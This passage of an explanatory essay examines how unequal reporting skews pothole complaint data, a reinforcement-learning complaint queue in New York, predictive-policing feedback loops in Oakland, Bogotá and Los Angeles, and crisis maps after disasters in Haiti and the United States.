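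By this measure, 407 squares under-reported and 583 over-reported. Streets in the under-reporting squares had an average score of 48.00, compared with 68.27 in the over-reporting squares, a gap that the city's public works department equates with two years of wear. Residents of the under-reporting squares were also less satisfied with street maintenance, rating it 2.15 out of 5 compared with 2.91. Their median income was $35,626, less than half the $76,768 in over-reporting squares, and 34% of them were white, compared with 80%.

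The 20-point gap in street scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula predicts more complaints where streets are worse, so a square with bad streets tends to be classed as under-reporting even if complaints have nothing to do with street condition. Dividing the city by income avoids this circularity. The table shows how many pothole repairs each income quarter of neighbourhoods would have received in 2017 under two allocation rules the researchers modelled, and how many repairs per mile the city actually made.

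| | Poorest quarter | Second | Third | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average street score | 49.8 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Modelled repairs, following complaints | 413 | 453 | 397 | 401 |
| Modelled repairs, following street scores | 543 | 425 | 378 | 319 |
| Actual repairs per mile | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

In a model, a city that followed complaints would make 24% fewer repairs in the poorest quarter than one that followed street scores. This is good evidence that complaints are a poor guide to need, but the shortfall was not observed in actual repairs. In practice, the richest quarter got the fewest repairs per mile, and the median time from complaint to repair was four days in both under-reporting and over-reporting squares. However, crews fixed fewer potholes in the average under-reporting square, 2.4 against 2.9, even though its streets were worse.

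Residents of poorer neighbourhoods did complain, but a larger share of their complaints concerned the condition of buildings and land, and a smaller share concerned streets. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that people who face serious hazards save their calls for those. Shares are an awkward measure of this, because a neighbourhood that complains more about buildings will have a lower share of complaints about streets even if it reports every pothole. Still, a correction designed for pothole reports could be wrong for reports of derelict houses.

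### Cameras and complaints in Jamaica Plain

Kansas City's inspectors judged streets by eye, which takes time. In Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood, a company called Cyvl used a faster method, a vehicle with cameras and laser sensors, and detected 4,856 pavement defects. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares these defects with 187,408 resident reports from 14 years. In a sample of 1,000 reports, 79 had a detected defect within 50 metres.

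Differences in what the resident reports and the machine scan covered, and when, can explain the low overlap of 7.9% without any conflict between them about the state of the streets. The scan recorded the streets at one time, so it would not have found a pothole that a resident reported ten years earlier and the city then filled. Only 13,896 of the resident reports, about 7%, asked for a pothole repair. Many others concerned parking or rubbish and could match a nearby road defect only by accident. Nearly two thirds of the machine's detections were cracks, which residents rarely report.

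According to the article, 99% of the detected defects had no resident report. If the analysis checked them against only the 1,000 sampled reports, about one in every 187 reports, most would have had no match even if residents had reported every defect.

Measuring bias between neighbourhoods requires reporting rates from at least two of them. Even if residents of Jamaica Plain reported exactly 7.9% of their street defects, repairs would be misdirected only if residents elsewhere reported a different share. To find out, a city would need to scan several neighbourhoods, match the defects with reports of the same type from the same months, and compare the share that residents had reported in each place.

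In the article's one comparison with the rest of Boston, reports from Jamaica Plain rose by 234.5% after the city launched a new 311 app in August 2015, compared with 82.3% citywide. The article attributes the larger rise to the neighbourhood's young, educated and tech-savvy population. That is plausible, but the figures count only reports, so the benchmark problem applies here too.

### Teaching a complaint queue to be fair

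If an organisation knows that complaints are skewed, it might try to build fairness into the system that sorts them. *Scaling the Queue* tests this on complaints to New York's Department of Buildings about hazards such as faulty boilers, missing heat and unsafe scaffolds. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn a high score, called the reward. Here the actions include sending an inspector at once, grouping a complaint with similar ones, and deferring it. The reward is

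$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{speed}} - \alpha_2 r_{\text{cost}} + \alpha_3 r_{\text{equity}} + \alpha_4 r_{\text{retention}},$$

where the last term rewards keeping housing units in use and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. This is a proxy objective with fairness written into it. The original fairness term was

$$r_{\text{equity}} = -\left|\frac{n_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{high}}} - \frac{n_{\text{low}}}{N_{\text{low}}}\right|,$$

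where $n$ is the number of complaints that the program correctly escalates from high-income or low-income areas, and $N$ is the number of complaints from those areas. The program earns the best possible value, zero, when it escalates the same share of complaints from both.

This term divides by complaints, so it carries over the reporting gap, as did the housing office's records that showed equal treatment of its two buildings. In the pothole example, each area has 100 hazards, but one has 90 reports and the other has 30. A program that escalates half the complaints in each area, 45 and 15, gets a perfect fairness score.

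The researchers recognise this problem and propose dividing by the estimated number of hazards instead. In the example, the score for the same decisions would fall from 0 to −0.3. The program could get back to zero by escalating 30 complaints from each area, but that would use up every complaint from the low-income one, and no reward can make the program escalate complaints that nobody filed. If the department could handle 80 escalations, it would have to leave 20 unused or let the gap reopen.

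The proposed correction also appears to adjust in the wrong direction. Following Liu and colleagues' work on reporting delays in New York and Chicago, it assumes that duplicate reports show how readily residents report. More duplicates should then mean a higher chance that a hazard gets reported, but the printed formula sets that chance to one minus the share of reports that are duplicates, so more duplicates lower it. In Kansas City, about 19% of pothole complaints in over-reporting squares were duplicates or outside the city's responsibility, compared with under 4% in under-reporting squares. If all of these were counted as duplicates, the formula would put the chance of a report at about 81% in over-reporting squares and over 96% in under-reporting ones. It would therefore add more unseen potholes to the estimates for neighbourhoods that already complain most.

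The researchers tested New York's current rules on past records and found that the poorest areas got fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest, even for complaints of similar severity. A learned program with the fairness term came close to parity while processing about 4–7% fewer complaints. Without the term, the learned program narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers say in one place that they use the reporting correction and in another that it is their highest-priority extension, so it is unclear whether these results include it. The safest reading is that the program came close to treating complaints, but not necessarily hazards, equally.

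Its other results were mixed. On boiler records, the better of two learning methods caught 98.7% of defects, but only 22% of the inspections it ordered would have found one. In a simulation of heating complaints, another learned program closed about 101 violations in a year, compared with 80 for random choices. For elevators, the department's existing rule beat every learned program. The researchers describe their programs as prototypes, and the department has not used them on live complaints. They also warn that areas with few escalations will have few recorded defects, so retraining on those records could gradually reduce service there. However, they report no experiment that repeatedly retrained a program on its own results.

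### Do fewer complaints lead to fewer repairs?

Many studies of 311 measure how long a city takes to respond to a complaint. *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery* (Hamel and Holliday, 2024) analysed about 42 million requests from 13 large American cities. White, wealthy neighbourhoods got faster responses on average, but not when requests of the same type were compared. Poorer and less white neighbourhoods tended to request services that take more time and resources. This is a reason for caution about simpler comparisons, such as an analysis of roughly 466,000 Philadelphia requests, reported by The Philadelphia Citizen, that found faster service in richer ZIP codes.

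Smartphones may even have helped disadvantaged residents who did complain. Tucker and Yu (2018), in *Does IT Lead to More Equal Treatment?*, studied 464,683 Boston cases and found that the city resolved complaints from more educated areas sooner. The gap was smaller for complaints sent through the city's reporting app, which attaches a photo and an exact location, than for phone calls. People who choose an app may differ from people who call, so Tucker and Yu also used differences in local phone signal, which affect app use but have little to do with a neighbourhood's demographics, and got the same result. The finding doesn't address Crawford's concern about residents without smartphones.

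These response times are measured from the first complaint, so they don't cover potholes that nobody reports. Tracking unreported damage requires inspecting the same places twice. Boston's public works department did this for its sidewalks in 2012 and 2015, scoring them from 0 to 100. The most direct evidence on how complaints relate to repairs is *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (de Benedictis-Kessner, 2023), which matched 24,527 stretches of sidewalk across the two surveys and counted the repair requests made on each street between them.

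Sidewalks improved by an average of 1.6 points in areas where the white share of residents was above the median, and worsened by 0.9 points in the rest. The racial difference remained after adjusting for the sidewalks' condition in 2012, but the income difference did not. Sidewalks in whiter areas improved whether or not anyone complained, while those in less white areas improved as much only on streets with at least three requests.

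Less white areas had both fewer complaints and less repair. But unequal complaining can't be the whole explanation, because sidewalks in whiter areas improved even without requests. Discovered incidents, which city workers log when they notice a broken sidewalk while doing another job, may explain part of the gap. Workers logged an average of 19 such repairs in whiter areas and 16 in the others, a difference that seems too small to explain much.

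The study is also descriptive. Streets with three requests may have been busier or had more visible damage, and either could have led to repairs without the requests. Requests and racial makeup together explained less than 1% of the variation in how sidewalks changed. Nobody has run an experiment in which a city encourages residents of randomly chosen streets to report problems and then checks whether those streets get more repairs.

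Without waiting for that proof, Boston announced a programme in 2018 to build sidewalks where people need them most and to handle repair requests differently, as described on the city's *StreetCaster* page. *What do data and broken sidewalks have to do with equity?*, by Stantec, an engineering firm that worked for the city, reports that areas with the most complaints and higher incomes often had good sidewalks already.

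People who need repairs may still be reluctant to request them. Harvard Kennedy School researchers (2026) found that some Bostonians believe reporting a pothole could bring immigration agents to their street. Residents also see more benefit in making a request when the city has already solved a problem for them or someone they know. People who see few repairs could therefore give up reporting, creating the feedback loop in the pothole example. However, the researchers describe residents' expectations and don't measure whether reports later fell.

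## When do policing predictions feed on their own records?

Police record many offences only because an officer was there to see them, so a department that sends patrols where its records show crime will collect more records from the same places. Pothole reports differ because a resident can make one whether or not a road crew is nearby.

Predictive policing software automates this habit. According to R Street, a US think tank, the most widely used product was PredPol, which used past crime records to pick boxes about 500 feet across for officers to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* analyzes what such a system learns in the long run, using the earlier model of one officer and two districts.

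### Equal crime, unequal patrols

A police department's predictions can be modelled with an urn that holds one red ball for every past record from district A and one black ball for every past record from district B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

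Suppose a visit to either district turns up a crime with the same probability λ. If A's share of the balls is $x$, the officer goes to A with probability $x$, and the chance that the next new ball is red is

$$\frac{x\lambda}{x\lambda + (1-x)\lambda} = x.$$

On average, new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones. The split of patrols eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many records each district had at the start. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely. If A starts with three and B with one, A ends up with most of the patrols in seven runs out of eight.

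Starting with more recorded incidents makes the final split of patrols more predictable but no more accurate. The two regions of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 incidents. If both regions had the same true crime rate, the first would still end up with about 62% of patrols on average, and with between 59% and 65% in 95% of runs. If a coin toss decided where officers went each day, police would learn that the rates were the same.

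### A difference of one percentage point

Now suppose a visit turns up crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The paper's goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so A's fair share is 10/21, or 47.6%. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x + 0.11\,(1-x)}.$$

When $x$ is 50%, this fraction equals 47.6%, which happens to be the fair share. But the new balls pull $x$ down, and once $x$ reaches 47.6%, the fraction is only 45.2%. The fraction is below $x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps drifting down. In the long run, all patrols go to B with probability 1.

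With rates this close, B's records come to dominate very slowly. In the model, the number of records from A grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number from B, so from an even start, B's records would have to grow about 100-billion-fold before they outnumbered A's ten to one. Discarding old records speeds this up. If 1% of the balls disappear each day, as in the paper's simulations, a ten-to-one split takes about seven years, ignoring chance.

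Larger differences in crime also speed up the process. The paper simulated the two Oakland regions with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols were going to the first region, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

### Adding residents' reports

Real police files also contain incidents that residents report, which come from both districts regardless of where the officer is. Let $w_d$ be the weight the system gives to discovered incidents and $w_r = 1 - w_d$ the weight it gives to reported ones. The officer discovers crime at rates $d_A$ and $d_B$, and residents report it at rates $r_A$ and $r_B$. On an average day, the file gains $w_r r_A + x\,w_d d_A$ from A and $w_r r_B + (1-x)\,w_d d_B$ from B.

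The split stops drifting when A's share of the new records equals its share of the old ones. Solving for that point gives

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}.$$

Here $\lambda^*$ is A's share of all reports, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the weight of all reports to the difference in discoveries. The paper initially assumes that residents report crime at the true rate, so $\lambda^*$ is also A's fair share. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 21 and $x^*$ is $11 - \sqrt{111}$, or 46.4%.

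| Weight on discovered incidents | District A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% (fair share) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0% |

The paper correctly concludes that reports can weaken the feedback loop but can't remove it. When two districts have similar crime rates, however, the loop does little damage until discoveries make up most of the records. If about 6% of records are discoveries, as in the crime data described earlier, A loses less than 0.2 percentage points. The loop is therefore a serious concern for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find for themselves, and a minor one for burglary.

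The assumption that reports are accurate matters more. Suppose crime is equal in both districts, but A's residents report it half as often as B's. The discovery rates are then equal, so their difference drops out of the equation and A's long-run share of patrols is one third. This share is the same however much weight the system gives to discoveries, as long as it gives reports some weight. The officer's own findings are unbiased, but they come in proportion to the patrols, so they match whatever split the reports produce.

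### Discarding records from heavily patrolled districts

The paper proposes breaking the loop by changing which discoveries enter the urn. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the discovery only if that ball has the other district's colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department keeps 10% of its discoveries from A and 90% of those from B. When crime is equal, A yields nine times as many discoveries, but the department keeps the same number from each district, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. When crime differs, the kept records have the same ratio as the true crime rates, so the patrols move towards the fair split.

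The department in this example throws away 82% of its discoveries. It could instead keep them all and divide each one by the chance that a patrol would visit its district, as statisticians do in surveys that sample some people more often than others. Either way, it should not discard or reweight reported incidents, because they don't depend on where the officer goes.

The paper also tested the correction on PredPol's published formula, using Oakland data. It simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the formula each day on the previous 180 days. Without the correction, the split varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the fair share. The corrected results were still noisy, but the split fluctuated around the fair share.

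A police department could apply this filter without access to the software's internals. But it would have to know how likely officers were to visit each place, and it would need at least a few visits everywhere, perhaps at random, since reweighting can't restore missing records. The paper also warns that its correction might fail if reports don't reflect true crime.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, the best-known study of bias in predictive policing. PredPol's formula borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It predicts the crime rate in box $n$ at time $t$ as

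$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega (t - t_i)},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's usual level of crime. Each past incident, at time $t_i$, adds a boost whose total size is $\theta$ and which fades at rate $\omega$. The formula makes no distinction between a record that a victim started and one that a patrol produced.

Lum and Isaac checked Oakland's police records against a measure of drug crime that didn't come from the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, than elsewhere.

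Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's formula on police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The formula repeated a pattern already in the records. This result doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the imaginary patrols added nothing to those records.

In a separate simulation of the loop, police recorded 20% more crime wherever the formula sent them. The gap between predicted rates in targeted places and those elsewhere then kept widening. This shows how the formula reacts to extra recorded crime, but the 20% was assumed rather than measured from real patrols.

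Critics of the study objected that people don't always use drugs at home, and that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. The study chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live. The second criticism may also be weaker than it looks, since Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company predicted drug crime.

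As The Markup (2021) noted, the Oakland study used no predictions that a police department had received. The news outlet and its partner Gizmodo filled that gap with 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of US agencies. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) confirms that the targeting was uneven in practice, reporting persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it didn't. Determining how much of the difference reflected true crime would require an independent measure of crime for each neighbourhood, like the drug survey in Oakland.

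Police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so they probably discover more crime there before any software is involved. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2025) found from phone location data that officers spend more time in places with larger Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, both between cities and within them.

### Victims' reports in Bogotá

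PredPol has said that it excludes arrests, traffic citations and drug offences from its data. Excluding them would weaken a feedback loop driven by crimes that police discover themselves, but the data would still depend on who reports crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates a system that learns only from victims' reports.

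The researchers used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% had been victims, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these rates and deleted the unreported ones. They then trained a formula much like PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. Each day, the formula picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times and compared the formula's choices with the 50 squares where crime was truly highest.

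Two districts show what went wrong. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting.

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported | 13% | 28% |
| Reporting victims per 100 residents | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Predicted hot spots, as a share of true hot spots | 20.4% | 126.1% |

A square in Kennedy also needed much less crime to attract a patrol. On average, the lowest-crime square that the formula picked there had 0.27 true crimes a day, compared with 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district where only 15% of victims reported. When the researchers trained the formula on all crimes, including unreported ones, these differences mostly disappeared. The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so gaps in reporting can misdirect police without any feedback loop.

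The formula neglected Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, as well as other districts that were much poorer. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's low reporting rate partly reflects its mix of crimes, which includes more burglary and theft. The direction of the bias in another city would depend on who reports crime there.

The researchers tried dividing each prediction by its district's reporting rate from the survey. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the corrected predictions often placed them in the wrong squares within a district. Using one rate per district raises the prediction for every square in it by the same factor, whereas chance and local habits determine which crimes go missing from each square. A full correction would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Such surveys also usually record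 where victims live, which may not be where the crime took place.

### What the Los Angeles trial compared

Field evidence is needed to measure the size of a bias that simulations show is possible. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham co-founded PredPol.

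Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst independently mapped 20 boxes with a high risk of burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know which. The table shows arrests inside the boxes, with North Hollywood's figures adjusted because officers there used the algorithm's map on fewer days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes (Black share) | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes (Black share) |
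|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 (6%) | 61 (15%) |
| North Hollywood | 34 (26%) | 57 (26%) |
| Southwest | 102 (70%) | 208 (76%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, either inside the boxes or across the divisions. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had more recorded crime, and arrests per recorded crime were about the same or lower. Total arrests across each division barely changed.

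The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the racial makeup of arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points in the Black share to a rise of about 17. Isaac reanalysed the results and reported a significant increase in arrests of Black residents, but he converted the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents and then applied a test designed for counts. Foothill has few Black residents, so this treated two and nine arrests as if there had been many more. He correctly notes that arrests of Black people in Southwest's boxes rose by 122%, but all arrests in those boxes rose by 104%.

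The trial also couldn't measure how well either map matched true crime. The analysts and the algorithm both relied on police information, so if residents of a street never reported burglaries, both might leave that street out, and comparing the maps wouldn't show the omission. Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't address whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

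The experiments also could not detect a long-run feedback loop. They randomly assigned single days to the algorithm or the analysts, and arrests made on the algorithm's days went into the same police files that analysts used later, so any loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The longest of the three experiments lasted 239 days. To test for a loop, researchers would have to assign whole police divisions to one method or the other for several years and measure crime independently, for example with a survey of victims.

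Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to a system that learns from reports of a few types of property crime. They write that pessimism may be justified if a department switches to arrests or to crimes that police have discretion to pursue. The urn model also predicts the most trouble in those cases.

### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model leaves out deterrence, which is the reason police patrol. If patrols deter burglars, a patrolled area will produce fewer records, and the predictions could then send fewer officers there.

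Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured this in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 its police added two types of burglary to the crimes the software used for daytime patrols. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare similar boxes with and without an instruction to patrol, adjusting for each box's past crime.

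Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunfire, however, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase as large as the average number of such calls. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Weaker evidence suggests that recorded traffic incidents also rose.

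The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter car thieves, fewer victims report thefts, the predicted rate falls and patrols move elsewhere. If officers record offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, the predicted rate rises and the patrols stay. This jurisdiction's software used both kinds of record, since its inputs included gunfire calls as well as robberies and car thefts. The fall was larger than the rise, so patrols probably reduced the total records from a box.

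A loop that sends patrols away can also do harm. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a system could withdraw officers from a neighbourhood because they are preventing crime there. They also cite a randomized trial in Pittsburgh in which police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Patrols like those would add very few discovered crimes to police records.

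Jabri's results on race are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. Patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime but had no clear effect on arrests of Black people, so the gap between them widened. Both results can hold because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, whereas Jabri compared patrolling a box with leaving it alone. Jabri knew where the software told officers to go but not where they went. The study also measured how patrols changed the records without following those records into later predictions, so the claim that they affect those predictions still rests on what is known about the formula.

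Later research hasn't closed that gap. *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) uses more than 145,000 Baltimore crime records to trace racial bias from the occurrence of a crime to police contact, but it too simulates how patrols detect crime.

### Where police still use predictions

Standalone prediction software has become less common, partly because it often performed poorly. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a 2023 analysis of roughly 23,600 predictions found that they almost never matched reported crimes. A system trained on crime reports should at least be able to predict them, even though they are an incomplete measure of crime. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the same year Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first US city to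 ban predictive policing.

The EU went further in February 2025, when a ban in its AI Act took effect. R Street describes the ban as covering systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. Such a ban would not cover software that predicts only where crime will happen, which is the kind that the urn model, the Oakland study and the Bogotá study concern.

SoundThinking, a company known for its gunshot sensors, took over the clients of Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and now sells prediction as part of a wider set of tools. In the UK, police use algorithms to predict where and when crime will happen and who will commit it, according to Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*. The civil liberties group wants independent testing before any such system is used and binding rules on what data police can feed into it. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford,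 2026) describes a similar lack of rules in the United States, where departments increasingly use AI to draft reports and analyse evidence.

Some newer systems depend heavily on what police discover. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page reported in September 2026, citing the news site 404 Media, that the US Border Patrol analyses Americans' financial records and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop, although officers don't suspect them of any specific crime. Police can find contraband only in cars they stop, so if the agency trains its predictions on the results of these searches, it will learn nothing about the drivers it never selects.

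R Street prefers risk terrain modelling, which predicts crime from features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. It can flag a street before anyone has recorded a crime there, so it depends less on that street's own crime records. However, analysts still need crime records from somewhere to learn which features matter. If residents near vacant buildings rarely report crime, the model may treat vacant buildings as safe.

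Abandoning the software doesn't solve the problem either, because officers who plan patrols by hand use the same records. De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, registered an experiment to test whether senior Colombian police officers allow for differences in reporting. In each round, officers see the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate for two imaginary neighbourhoods, one from each of two cities. They earn more if they patrol the one with more crime, including unreported crime. For some officers, choosing a city raises the reporting rate in its next neighbourhood by 15 percentage points and lowers the rate in the other city's next neighbourhood by the same amount. An officer who looks only at the number of reports would then tend to keep choosing the same city.

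## Who is missing from crisis maps?

Police departments build up their records over years, but after an earthquake or a flood, rescuers have only hours or days to choose where to go. The disaster may also have cut the power and phone networks that residents need to ask for help. Volunteers and aid organisations try to supply the missing information with crisis maps, which show where people have asked for help or where buildings have collapsed.

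### How a message becomes a point on a map

People can be left off a crisis map at every step of making it from messages. A team collects texts or social media posts, picks out the ones that ask for help or describe damage, works out which place each one refers to, and plots them on a map for responders.

Crisis maps first miss the people who cannot send a message. Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-eastern United States in October 2012, left more than 8.5 million people without power, some of them for weeks, according to *Nowcasting Disaster Damage* (2015). As in the Queensland floods, tweets reveal little about places without power or a phone signal. *Mind the Gaps* (Samuels, 2020) adds that people on low incomes often get online through free Wi-Fi at work or in cafés, which close during a storm.

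Analysts then lose many of the messages that people do send. *Understanding Information Spreading in Social Media during Hurricane Sandy* (2017) started from about 52 million tweets, but only about 1.35% carried a location tag, and the analysis left out tweets that weren't in English. When a post has no tag, software has to find a place name in the text. *Empowering Disaster Response with Social Media and GeoAI* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared several such tools, which found between 30% and 84% of the place names.

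A study of Hurricane Harvey shows how these losses add up. When Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, the city's 911 line, which usually handles about 8,000 calls a day, received more than 56,000 in 15 hours, and some residents turned to Twitter instead. In *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021) began with 47 million tweets that contained storm-related words. They kept the 3,062 original English tweets that included a local ZIP code and read them by hand. Of these, 1,865 were rescue requests and 1,667 included a full address. After removing duplicates and a few addresses that the software couldn't place reliably, they had 824 locations.

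The first filter excluded requests that were written in Spanish or left out the ZIP code, so the total number of rescue requests is unknown. Volunteers who searched Twitter during the flood could also miss requests, because more than half of those the researchers found had no hashtag and almost half didn't mention any account, such as the Houston police's.

### Texts and collapsed buildings in Port-au-Prince

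The best-known crisis map followed the Haiti earthquake of 12 January 2010. Four days later, Haitians could text their location and needs to a free number, 4636. Most wrote in Haitian Creole, according to iRevolutions' *Ushahidi & The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response*. Volunteers translated the messages, sorted them into categories such as emergencies and security threats, and placed them on a map run by Ushahidi, a crisis-mapping platform. By the end of March the map held 3,596 reports.

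The map did reach some people whom a smartphone app would have missed. Haworth, Eriksen and McKinnon note in *Online tools can help people in disasters, but do they represent everyone?* that Creole speakers from poorer neighbourhoods contributed by text. But the volunteers made the map in English for Western aid workers, and as a result many of the people who had supplied its information couldn't use it.

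Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, tested whether the texts showed where buildings had collapsed. They took 1,645 reports from a square of Port-au-Prince 9 kilometres wide. Volunteer experts had already graded the 161,281 buildings there from aerial photographs, marking 33,796 as very heavily damaged or destroyed. The researchers then calculated

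$$K(r) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{heavily damaged buildings within distance } r \text{ of a report}],$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of such buildings per unit of area. If the reports had nothing to do with damage, $K(r)$ would equal $\pi r^2$, the area of the circle. It was significantly higher at distances of roughly 1 to 3 kilometres, but not below 1 kilometre. A circle with a radius of 2 kilometres covers about 16% of the study area, so this result would be little help to a rescue team choosing a street to search.

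Patrick Meier of Ushahidi took an early version of the analysis as evidence that text messages could predict damage with "surprisingly high accuracy". Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) disagreed in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*. Lum reanalysed data from the same sources and found that the texts added little or nothing to the prediction after she accounted for where buildings had stood before the earthquake. After the same adjustment, places with more texts had slightly fewer damaged buildings than expected.

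Most of the texts asked for food, water or medical help, and people may have left their collapsed homes before sending them. In some badly damaged areas, such as Saint Antoine, east of the National Palace, hardly anyone texted. In *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2*, the same three researchers compare the link between texts and damage to the one between children's shoe sizes and reading skills. Older children have bigger feet and read better, just as places with more buildings have more texts and more damage.

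Building density may not fully explain the link between texts and damage. Corbane and colleagues found that texts clustered much more strongly around heavily damaged buildings than around undamaged ones. Because $K(r)$ divides by the overall density of each type of building, this difference suggests that damage was more common within a few kilometres of the texts than in the study area as a whole. The two analyses are compatible if texts came from badly hit parts of the city but not from the worst-hit blocks within them. Neither analysis would justify treating an area without texts as undamaged.

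The damage data also had errors. When surveyors visited 6,492 buildings, their findings matched the grades from the photographs only 61% of the time, or 73% when the researchers used three broad grades instead of four. Building damage is also the wrong standard for judging a request for water, because a camp full of survivors belongs on a map of needs even if no building collapsed nearby.

### Staten Island during Hurricane Sandy

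At a coarse geographic scale, tweets about Hurricane Sandy tracked the storm quite well. Science News' *A storm of tweets followed Superstorm Sandy’s path* reported that, among 50 American cities, those closer to the storm's path sent more tweets about it. Other studies found that areas with more Twitter activity also tended to have larger economic losses.

The pattern could still fail badly in particular places. *Examining data imbalance in crowdsourced reports for improving flash flood situational awareness* (Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) summarises research that found little Twitter activity on Staten Island, although half of the deaths related to Sandy happened there. This widely repeated example appears to come from *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy*. Samuels cites that paper for a stronger claim, that half the deaths occurred in an area with no Twitter activity.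 Neither summary makes clear whether "half" refers to deaths in New York City or the whole region.

A good overall match can hide such a gap partly because of the size of the areas on the map. In Houston, Samuels found that the link between tweets per person and hurricane damage grew stronger as the areas got larger. The share of the city with too few tweets to analyse was 20% with areas of 20 square kilometres and 66% with areas of a quarter of a square kilometre. Larger areas make a map look more complete because they combine streets that have no tweets with busier ones nearby, but the people on the streets without tweets are still missing from the data.

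### Why two studies of Hurricane Harvey disagree

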